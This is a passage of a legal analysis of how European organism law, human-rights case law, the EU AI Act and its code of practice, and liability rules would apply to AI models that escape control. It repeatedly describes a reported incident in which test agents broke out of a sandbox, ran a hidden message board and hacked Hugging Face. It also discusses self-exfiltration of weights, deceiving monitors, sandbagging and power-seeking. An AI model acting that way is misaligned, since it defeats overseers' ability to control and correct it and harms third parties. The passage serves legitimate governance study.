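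Existing organism law does not cover software. The European Union directive defines an organism as "any biological entity capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". The British Act applies whether an organism reproduced naturally or artificially, but the organism or its parts must contain genetic material. Courts read criminal statutes narrowly, so a prosecutor could not apply these definitions to software, and a legislature would have to write a new law.

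It would also have to allow for physical differences between animals and models, some of which make the regulator's job harder. An animal spreads only as fast as it can travel and breed, and biologists can trap it or test soil and water for its DNA. A model can cross a border as fast as a network can carry a large file, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted data until someone runs it. But a highly capable model needs expensive machines that somebody owns, powers and charges for, so hosting companies are the natural ones to carry a duty to detect and disconnect copies. Organism law has no real equivalent, because an escaped animal feeds itself.

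Plants can be hard to eradicate, but an AI system may also anticipate and react to attempts to remove it. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. An authority might have to keep its plans secret from the system, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to inform the public promptly.

The most awkward difference concerns models whose developers publish the weights. The law tries to prevent organisms from being outside anyone's control, but that is the purpose of publishing an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. A law that copied the organism rules exactly would require consent for every such publication, including small models that pose no serious danger. A law that exempted all published models would not cover an escaped copy of one, although it might be as dangerous as a secret model. A threshold based on ability seems the least bad answer. The British definition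 already has a rough version of this, since it covers only organisms capable of causing harm.

### The victims of precaution

The EU's directive on genetically modified organisms is expressly based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before science has established it. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known case against strong forms of this principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precautions carry risks too. Slow drug approval protects some patients from dangerous medicines, but others die waiting for good ones. A ban on modified crops may leave some people with less to eat, so a government that must avoid every possible danger to health may neither allow the crops nor forbid them. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people concentrate on some dangers and overlook the rest.

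The objection is uncomfortable for anyone who wants the law to protect unidentified people, because the victims of precaution are usually unidentified too. If a regulator delays an AI system that would have found a treatment, a patient who dies as a result will never know it, and no court could name that patient. Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, concluded in 2023 that "we shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm" (quoted in Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert, 2024, *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*).

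Cocito and colleagues think inquiry should start earlier. They follow the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people sense something is wrong before they can say what it is. Officials who look only for risks, harms and damage that fit existing categories may miss the early signs. The message board at OpenAI is some evidence for this, since the company's leaders at first missed its significance. Schwarz's advice is also dangerous where the first meaningful harm may be irreversible.

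Sunstein accepts part of this reply. He proposes that governments guard against the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic and nobody can put a reliable probability on it, though they should still weigh the downsides of doing so. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had a similar aim in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), but set stricter conditions. The worst outcome must be unacceptable and realistic, its probability must be unknown, and people must care relatively little about the gains they would give up by being careful. Loss of control plausibly meets the first two conditions. The third is disputed because developers promise very large gains, especially in medicine.

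Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argues that if a possible harm is serious enough to justify a precaution, the precaution must not create another possible harm that is just as serious. This answers Sunstein's charge of contradiction, and it means that whether a precaution is justified depends on what a government proposes to do. Shutting down an unauthorised copy passes this test easily because the copy serves nobody, the hosting company can rent the machine to another customer, and the developer still has the original. A general halt to training more capable models is much harder to justify, since it would delay whatever good those models might do.

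Kaminski sees the opposite danger, that officials may never ask whether to allow a technology at all, because risk regulation usually starts from the assumption that society will use it and only needs to make it safer. Organism law lets officials decide that question, because the authority can refuse consent. It also lets researchers work with modified organisms in a laboratory, under conditions that get stricter as the danger increases. An AI law like this would burden developers little for work they kept contained, and most when they wanted to publish a model's weights. Sunstein's objection is strong in that last case, because refusing consent would deprive researchers and small companies of a tool that many of them could not build themselves.

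## Human rights courts and the state's duty to prevent danger

A legislature would have to pass any law on escaped AI models, but in Europe a court can sometimes hold that a state has a duty to pass one. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states. Anyone who believes one of them has breached it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, after first trying the national courts.

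Only states can be defendants before the Court, so nobody could bring a case there against OpenAI over the July intrusion. Nor could anyone bring one against the United States, which is not a party to the Convention. An applicant would have to argue that a European government had failed to protect people from a company's AI system. This argument is possible because some Convention rights carry a positive obligation, meaning that the state must protect people as well as refrain from harming them. The relevant rights are Article 2, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private life and the home and which the Court has extended to pollution that affects people's health.

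### Who counts as a victim

Article 34 lets a person, group or private organisation apply if they claim to be the victim of a violation. Normally the state's act or failure to act must have affected them directly, though close relatives can apply for someone who has died. The Court doesn't accept an *actio popularis*, a complaint that someone brings for the public because a law or policy seems wrong.

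Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights need not have lost money, and occasionally they need not prove that anything has happened to them. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law on secret surveillance, although none could show that the state had listened to their calls. The Court accepted them as victims because secrecy would otherwise have made the law impossible to challenge, but it upheld the law. People affected by an AI system that hides its activity could have similar difficulty proving it. But a company losing control of its software differs considerably from the situation in *Klass*, where the state itself carried out the surveillance under a published statute.

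### A danger the authorities knew about

In *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights set out most of what a state must do about dangerous activities. In April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the refuse buried about ten slum dwellings on the slope below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Two years earlier, experts had warned the local councils that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council had opposed another council's request to close the site temporarily.

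The Court held that the duty to protect life covers any activity, "whether public or not", in which life may be at stake. Turkey objected that anyone living near an airport or a nuclear power station might then have a claim. The judges answered that the remoteness of a risk is relevant to whether the state has breached its duty, but does not exclude a case from Article 2 at the outset.

Part of the duty applies before anyone has identified a particular danger. The state must have rules suited to the activity, covering its licensing, operation, security and supervision, with a procedure for finding shortcomings and errors. It must also respect the public's right to information. Once the authorities know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to people, they must take the practical steps needed to avert it. If people die, the state must investigate independently and be able to punish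 those responsible. Turkey also failed to meet this last requirement, since its courts had given two mayors suspended fines of about €9.70.

The Court accepted that it should not choose policies for Istanbul or impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on its authorities. It still ruled against Turkey because a gas-extraction system would have been effective and affordable.

For AI, the duty to have rules in advance is probably more useful than the duty to respond to a known risk. A procedure for finding errors in AI testing could have detected OpenAI's message board in May.

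### Climate change and the Swiss association

The tip clearly endangered Öneryıldız, who lived beside it, whereas climate change endangers almost everyone to some degree. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older Swiss women and an association with more than 2,000 members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, citing the danger of heatwaves for women of their age. The court rejected the four women's complaints and accepted the association's.

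To qualify as a victim in a climate case, an individual must show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection because no adequate measures exist to reduce the harm. The Court called this threshold especially high, and none of the four individual applicants met it. An association must be lawfully established, work to defend the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. It need not show that any of those people would qualify as a victim individually.

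The Court then found a breach of Article 8. Switzerland had failed to put a figure on its remaining emissions, for example through a carbon budget, and had missed its earlier targets. The judges did not decide whether Article 2 applied.

*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* argues that the judgment effectively excludes individuals as victims in climate cases. Winning also doesn't guarantee quick results. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the committee of governments that supervises compliance found Switzerland's measures still insufficient and requested another report in 2026.

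### Pollution without proof for each person

For decades, people illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in an area near Naples known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. Organised crime was often involved, and the authorities had known of the problem since at least 1988. Some of the residents who complained to the European Court of Human Rights had cancer or had lost relatives to it, while others were not ill. Italy argued that each resident needed clear scientific evidence that the pollution had harmed them.

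The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), disagreed and found a violation of Article 2. The pollution posed a sufficiently serious, genuine and imminent risk to life, and uncertainty about its exact effect on a particular applicant did not cancel the duty to protect. Investigating the risk was itself part of that duty, so a state could not escape by leaving it uninvestigated. Francis Taylor Building's *Putting Out Fires* (2025) describes this as the first Article 2 violation in an environmental pollution case. (*Öneryıldız* also concerned waste, but there an explosion killed people.)

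This helps applicants who cannot trace the cause of their own injury, but they still had to show that the danger had reached where they lived. Official reports and health studies had documented contamination and higher cancer rates in the area, and the government had listed 90 affected municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. The Court rejected nine applicants because they or their relatives had not lived in a listed municipality. Some of them came from places entirely surrounded by listed municipalities.

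The Court also refused to hear complaints from five associations, explaining that the Swiss judgment had given associations standing for reasons specific to climate change and that the residents near Naples could apply themselves. The individual applicants did not have to sue for damages first, because money would not remove the waste or clean the land. The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to carry out a clean-up strategy, with independent monitoring and a public information platform.

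### Nuclear risk and future freedom in Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also obliges the state to protect life and health. In the 1970s a farmer who lived within a mile of a planned nuclear reactor at Kalkar challenged its licence. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that produces plutonium usable as fuel. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was specific enough to permit fast breeders.

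The court upheld the Act, which allowed a licence even if nobody could completely exclude future damage. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it had to be. Demanding absolute certainty would have ruled out almost any technology. The judges held that citizens must bear the uncertainties that remain beyond the threshold of "practical reason".

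The ruling contains no figure for how unlikely an accident must be. The court left the choice to parliament and the government because "legal criteria for such decisions do not exist", and added that parliament might have to reconsider if circumstances changed. The ruling might imply that an accident a thousand times worse must be a thousand times less likely, which would make the acceptable probability of human extinction practically zero, though the court did not make this calculation. Political opposition later kept the finished reactor from ever starting up.

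*Kalkar* is of limited help with AI. Engineers could at least estimate how often a pump or valve would fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a model escaping and then causing a disaster.

The Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the problem of irreversible danger in its climate order, summarised in *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The complainants, many of them young, argued that Germany's 2019 climate law allowed too many emissions. The court let individuals complain although the law affected nearly everyone in Germany. Future harm was enough, at least where nobody could reverse the process once it had begun. The court denied standing to the environmental associations, so its result on standing was the opposite of Strasbourg's in the Swiss case. Unborn people had no enforceable rights, though the state had a general duty to protect future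 generations.

The complainants lost their claim that the state had breached its duty to protect life and health. The Federal Constitutional Court finds a breach of that duty only if the state has taken no precautions, has chosen plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate ones, or falls significantly short of the goal. The complainants won their claim about freedom because the law permitted so many emissions before 2030 that Germany might later have to restrict almost every part of daily life to stay within its remaining carbon budget. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out what would happen after 2030.

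A complainant could try the same argument about AI, claiming that a government that lets developers lose control of dangerous models now may have to impose emergency limits on computing or networks later. But the climate ruling rested on a clause of the Basic Law about the natural foundations of life and on a rough estimate of how much carbon Germany could still emit. No comparable clause or estimate exists for AI, and it would be hard to show that current law already makes those later limits unavoidable.

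### The copying and accumulation cases

In the copying case, the seriousness of the danger depends on what the model can do. An idle copy of a weak model threatens nobody's life. Even if the model is highly capable and a copy might threaten lives, a court would still want evidence of how it could kill people and how soon.

The government probably would not know about the copy. Whether it should have known depends on whether it had reason to require developers to report escapes. Since the July intrusion, a government would find it harder to claim that it was taken by surprise.

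An applicant would struggle most to show whom the escaped copy endangers, because the danger isn't confined to one place. An ordinary resident would therefore probably fail in Strasbourg, because the case would look like an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought on behalf of the general public. An association could argue that loss of control, like climate change, is a common concern of humankind. But the Court also based its exception for associations in climate cases on the need to share burdens between generations, which fits an escaped model less well. An applicant would have a much better case if the copy entered the systems of a hospital or power company, because the patients or customers would be an identifiable group facing a known danger.

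In Germany, an individual would be more likely to get a hearing, particularly if the copy could not be recalled. But the complaint would probably fail on the merits, because the government could cite the EU AI Act as a precaution that was not plainly unsuitable.

The accumulation case is weaker on every point. Nobody's life is in danger, and the Convention's separate protection of property does not help people who have lost nothing. The authorities also have no warning to act on, since each transaction is lawful and looks normal. An applicant could complain only that the state had no rules for AI systems that trade unsupervised, and would first have to persuade the Court that such trading is a dangerous activity.

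A state could much more easily be held responsible for danger from a test it ran itself. In *Öneryıldız*, the Court counted it against Turkey that the authorities had set up and authorised the tip themselves. Britain is a party to the Convention, and its AI Security Institute ran the July hacking exercise. That exercise endangered no lives, as far as anyone knows, but if a similar one did, the government could not easily blame a private developer.

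Even a good claim would take years. The Strasbourg judgments came eleven years after the Istanbul explosion and about ten after the Italian residents applied, while the July intrusion was over within days. The Court can order interim measures when someone faces imminent and irreparable harm, but it uses them mostly to stop deportations. Such litigation is more likely to push governments into regulating than to stop a particular system.

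### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Strasbourg Court and separate from the European Union, also has a treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024 and was the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. Its parties must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies for human rights violations and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. The duty to manage risk does not depend on a named victim, so it could apply to the copying case if officials regarded an escaped model as a risk to human rights.

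The treaty lets states either apply its main obligations to private companies or address the risks by other appropriate measures. Ukraine chose other measures, according to a declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security, and it exempts research on systems not yet available for use unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That limit on the research exemption matters because the July intrusion began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. A test in which a model can break into other companies' systems should fall within the treaty, but a developer that believed its sandbox was secure would probably have concluded beforehand that the research exemption applied.

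The treaty has no court to hear individual complaints, and governments supervise it through a conference of the parties. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five ratifications but not the three, because the Union is not a member state. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date of entry into force in June 2026.

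The treaty could influence the Strasbourg court before then. In *Öneryıldız*, the judges cited two Council of Europe conventions on environmental damage as evidence of European standards, although neither had entered into force.

### Whether a court could set the limit

The case for extending rights law to loss of control is that the Court has extended it before. The Court applied it to a single rubbish tip and later to pollution across an area of Italy where 2.9 million people live. The Convention mentions neither pollution nor climate change, but the judges treat it as a living instrument, to be interpreted in the light of present conditions. They have also held that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from investigating a danger. A government that waited for conclusive proof that AI systems could permanently escape control might therefore be found in breach, as Italy was.

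The more practical objection concerns evidence. In the Swiss case, the judges could rely on decades of climate science and on temperature goals that Switzerland had itself accepted. No equivalent goal exists for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gathers the research but does not define an acceptable level of risk, so a court would have to choose between experts without an agreed standard.

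Critics also question the Court's authority. Tim Eicke, the only judge to dissent in the Swiss case, thought the majority had exceeded the Court's legitimate powers. He feared that governments would spend their time on litigation instead of acting on climate change. The German judges in *Kalkar* had similar doubts about taking such decisions away from elected politicians. A Strasbourg ruling that set a limit on how capable an AI model may be would be open to both criticisms.

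The Court could more easily defend a narrower ruling that a state must have some rules on containment, require reports of escapes and be able to investigate them. It could reach that ruling without estimating the chance of catastrophe. Turkey and Italy both lost their cases because their authorities had neglected similarly ordinary precautions, and the judges did not have to decide how much risk a society should accept.

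Someone would still have to qualify as a victim, which seems a greater obstacle than Article 2. The Court could remove this obstacle by letting associations represent the public in AI cases, as it did for climate change. But it refused to let associations represent people living among toxic waste in an area with raised cancer rates, so it is unlikely to allow this for people whose only complaint is an idle copy of an AI on an unknown server.

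## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union already has the kind of rules that the Strasbourg court could most easily demand. The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires developers of the most capable models to look for dangers in advance, secure their models and report serious incidents. Officials enforce these duties, so nobody has to qualify as a victim first. The duty to look for dangers covers loss of control fairly easily, but the duty to report is much narrower. Neither clearly applies to a model still in testing, as most of the agents in the July intrusion were.

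### What counts as a systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into products. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers.

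The definition covers foreseeable effects, including those on society as a whole, so it requires neither an actual injury nor an individual victim. It comes close to putting Smuha's concept of societal harm into a statute. The reference to the market fits Huq's point that European law was always a project of building markets, but it probably excludes few risks, since anything that endangered the public on a large scale would also disrupt trade.

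The Act's reference to the value chain fits loss of control less easily, because an escaped copy of a model would spread over a network rather than from supplier to customer. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, mentions models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control". Recitals are not binding, though a court would probably follow this one.

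A model's ability to copy itself may be a systemic risk, even if a single idle copy is not. The same is true of the ability to mislead monitoring in the concealment case. In the accumulation case, it does not matter whether each transaction is lawful, because the definition concerns the foreseeable effect on society of a model that can gather resources without limit. The break-in case is the easiest to classify, since a model able to attack companies at scale clearly threatens public security.

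### Classification and the duties in Article 55

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In doing so, it may consider how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The power to designate models below the threshold could become important, because the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do and a poor guide to whether its developer can stop it.

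Once a model has this classification, Article 55 requires its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the machines it runs on against security breaches.

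The security duty comes closest to a rule on containment, because a model that moves its own weights to a rented server has got past the protection around them. A regulator could treat weak protection as a breach even if no copy ever got out. The useful duties for the concealment and accumulation cases are evaluation and risk assessment, which apply before anything has gone wrong.

### The code's list of warning signs

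A voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the Commission explains how to test for loss of control, which Article 55 does not. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign its safety chapter to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model".

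The code also lists possible sources of these risks. The capabilities most relevant to loss of control are:

- operating autonomously and planning far ahead
- deceiving people and evading human oversight
- reasoning about itself, including recognising a test
- copying or improving itself, or altering the environment it runs in
- automating AI research
- attacking computer systems, using tools and controlling physical equipment.

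A model that can do these things may never do them unprompted, so signatories must also examine its tendencies. The list includes departing from human intentions or values, behaving unreliably, ignoring legal duties that would bind a person in the same position, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, and colluding with other AI systems. The experts published the list a year before OpenAI's agents acted in July, and several of the tendencies fit what those agents did quite well.

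Signatories must build scenarios for each risk, test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. For loss of control, they must also define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Before release, they send a report justifying that judgement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

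The code's weakness is that each company makes the first decision about how much risk is acceptable from a model it wants to sell. Germany's Constitutional Court left the equivalent decision about nuclear reactors to parliament and the government. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning but has no agreed figure to judge it against.

This is still the first existing rule to cover the accumulation case directly. The list includes power-seeking whether or not it breaks any law or costs anyone money. It also includes the concealment case, which is harder to assess because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. The code defines deception to include deliberately under-performing in an evaluation, and it requires the safety margin to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, but a sufficiently deceptive model could defeat both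 precautions.

Signatories must also secure a model's weights against insiders, and the code counts a model that takes its own weights as an insider threat. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights. Each release of a stronger open model, such as Kimi K3, can therefore free the developers of weaker models from this duty. The exemption for weaker models makes sense for theft, since a thief could download something better, but it makes less sense when a model copies itself, because the developer may still want to know that this has begun.

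### Serious incidents

The duty to report looks backwards. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its outcome, as DLA Piper (2025) sets out. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
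- serious harm to property or the environment.

An event that only comes close to such an outcome does not meet the definition. This fits poorly with the purpose of reporting, at least as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains it for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The Commission wants reporting on those systems to serve as an "early warning system" that reveals harmful patterns. If an event counts only once it has caused a death or a breakdown, some dangers will be reported late and others not at all.

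The code goes further by requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody is hurt. The breach may be a cyberattack or the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", in which the model itself or an unauthorized outsider accesses the weights or moves them out of secure storage. Other deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

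Read alone, this covers the copying case exactly. But the glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines "serious incident". A company could therefore argue that a model taking its own weights triggers the five-day deadline only if it leads to one of the outcomes in Article 3(49). The list of what to report also implies some injury, since it includes "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group".

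There are reasonable answers to that argument. The code calls for interpretation according to its purpose, and the experts are unlikely to have set a deadline for reporting self-exfiltration if it counted only when someone got hurt. A developer that loses secret weights may also have suffered serious harm to its own property. According to Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance is not binding. A signatory would be unwise to keep quiet about an escaped copy, but if the Commission fined it for doing so, it would have a respectable defence in court.

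The break-in raises the same difficulty, even though it had a victim. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable, though future incidents may not be. One way to reach their result is through fundamental rights. If the private data the agents copied included information about identifiable people, the attack may have involved a breach of data protection duties. The duty to report would then depend on what the files contained, which has little to do with how far the agents were out of control.

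In the concealment case, the developer cannot report what it has not noticed, and the deception alone produces none of the listed outcomes. The accumulation case produces none of them either, even after the developer finds out. The code does recognise a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can oblige a signatory to reconsider its safety measures and update its report to the AI Office, but the code sets no separate deadline for near misses. The unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May would fit this category best, if the rules applied to the models at all.

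### Models in testing and models that never leave the company

That assumption is doubtful. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Zhang Ying, in a commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), combines this with the definition of a provider as someone who puts a model on the EU market. On that reading, Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased model, however dangerous. Küsters likewise thinks, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that the July attack probably falls outside the duty to report.

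The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and politicians are unsure what this means when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The July test is difficult to classify as real-world testing, even after the agents reached Hugging Face, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run to gather data and check compliance. OpenAI was not running such a trial on Hugging Face, which its agents reached by accident.

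DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* makes a better argument, that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. But about 95% of the attacking agents were runs of the internal research model. If that model was a variant of a released one, the code might cover it, because the code's glossary treats the most advanced versions, and those with few safeguards, as part of the same model. If it was a separate model that OpenAI never meant to release, Zhang's argument is stronger.

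The Commission has used guidance to try to narrow this gap. It treats a model's life as starting with its first large training run, and signatories to the code of practice accept that they should manage risks throughout that life, including before release. This works for a model that will be sold, because by the time it is on sale its developer must be able to show that it assessed the risks during development. It works less well for a model that a company uses only internally, because the Act would apply only once the model was put on the market.

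Purely internal use is a related gap. One recital would exempt a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which helps, but a recital cannot extend the Act to a model that its articles exclude. A developer could use such a model for months to write software or do research, giving it access to its own weights and a great deal of computing power. Those conditions favour the copying and concealment cases, and the company might have no duty to report either to the AI Office.

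Article 55 also binds companies that did not sign the code if their models are on the EU market. They must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission expects them to compare their measures with the code's. Meta, whose model also hacked real systems during testing, refused to sign in July 2025, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that did not sign must assess systemic risks, but they have not promised to treat loss of control as one, or to report within five days. In the copying case, they could rely on Article 3(49) and report nothing. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for national security.

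### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. It can now demand information and get access to a model to evaluate it. Lucilla Sioli, its director, told members of the European Parliament that it could also fine companies up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

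The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names loss of control among the risks that providers must address. It also announces a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. This tool may be the most valuable part of the system in the copying and concealment cases, since staff may be the only people who know what happened. An OpenAI employee with access to such a tool could have reported the message board in May.

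These powers are better suited to a product on sale than to a copy running outside its provider's control. The AI Office can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, but only after evaluating the model. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Neither order shuts down a copy on a rented server, and the Act gives the AI Office no express power over the server's owner. The evaluation unit is also small, with 36 people according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It has to supervise companies that can launch tens of thousands of agents on a single test.

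The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July, changed little about the rules on systemic risk. It postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. Enforcement against general-purpose models began on 2 August as scheduled. Until the postponed obligations apply, the Act addresses loss of control mainly through its rules on models. Without the delay, a system that got out of control while helping to run a power grid, for example, would have faced the high-risk rules as well.

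### The European response to the July intrusion

Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also notified the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July under the five-day rule.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* describes two other incidents that OpenAI did not report. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, in May, agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent researchers made this public in September and believe the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says it could not confirm this, and that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks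 and to collect public information. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly. Article 3(49) gives this reading some support, because neither incident seems to have caused any of the outcomes it lists, although in both cases agents acted on sites nobody had sent them to.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Zhang puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether models run in environments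 they cannot break out of.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed the requests without naming the companies. No fine has followed. A fine for the July intrusion could be challenged because the research exemption may apply and because the intrusion took place about three weeks before the AI Office could impose penalties, although the duties were already in force.

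The AI Office may learn a good deal from the answers, but it will again depend on the companies for much of the evidence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the European system for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack happened only because OpenAI agreed to it.

### Compensation for damage

Separate laws govern compensation, and they focus on individual victims. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new version applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for damage that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless.

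Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover financial loss alone, or a breach of privacy that causes none of the listed damage.

In the copying case, a court might well find the model defective, since people are entitled to expect that a product will not install itself elsewhere, but the claim would fail for lack of damage. The claim is weaker still in the accumulation case, where at most a competitor has lost some money. Concealment by itself causes no listed damage, but if a deceptive model later injured someone, the new rules on evidence would help the claimant, including one whose best evidence was a log that the model had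 falsified. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose documents, and it can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Hugging Face could not claim under the directive for the break-in, because it is a company and the agents attacked its business systems. A private user could claim if the agents had destroyed their family photographs, but copying them would not count as destruction. The manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which would cover an internal research model.

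Data protection law is more generous to individuals. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a well-founded fear that someone may misuse one's personal data can itself count as damage. A user whose details the agents had copied might therefore have a claim against whoever was responsible for a breach of the data rules. European law rarely compensates people for living with a risk in this way, and because the rule covers only personal data, someone who merely feared the copy on the server would get nothing.

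In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would not have changed the result in the copying, concealment or accumulation cases, since claimants would still have had to prove damage that national law recognised. In a case like the break-in, it could have helped a company link the attack to the developer's carelessness, though Hugging Face would have had little need for that help after OpenAI published its own account of how the agents got out.

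## Private lawsuits, insurance and the requirement of damage in the United States

American law relies on private lawsuits more than European law does. The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act, so much of the pressure on careless developers has to come from people who sue them for their losses.

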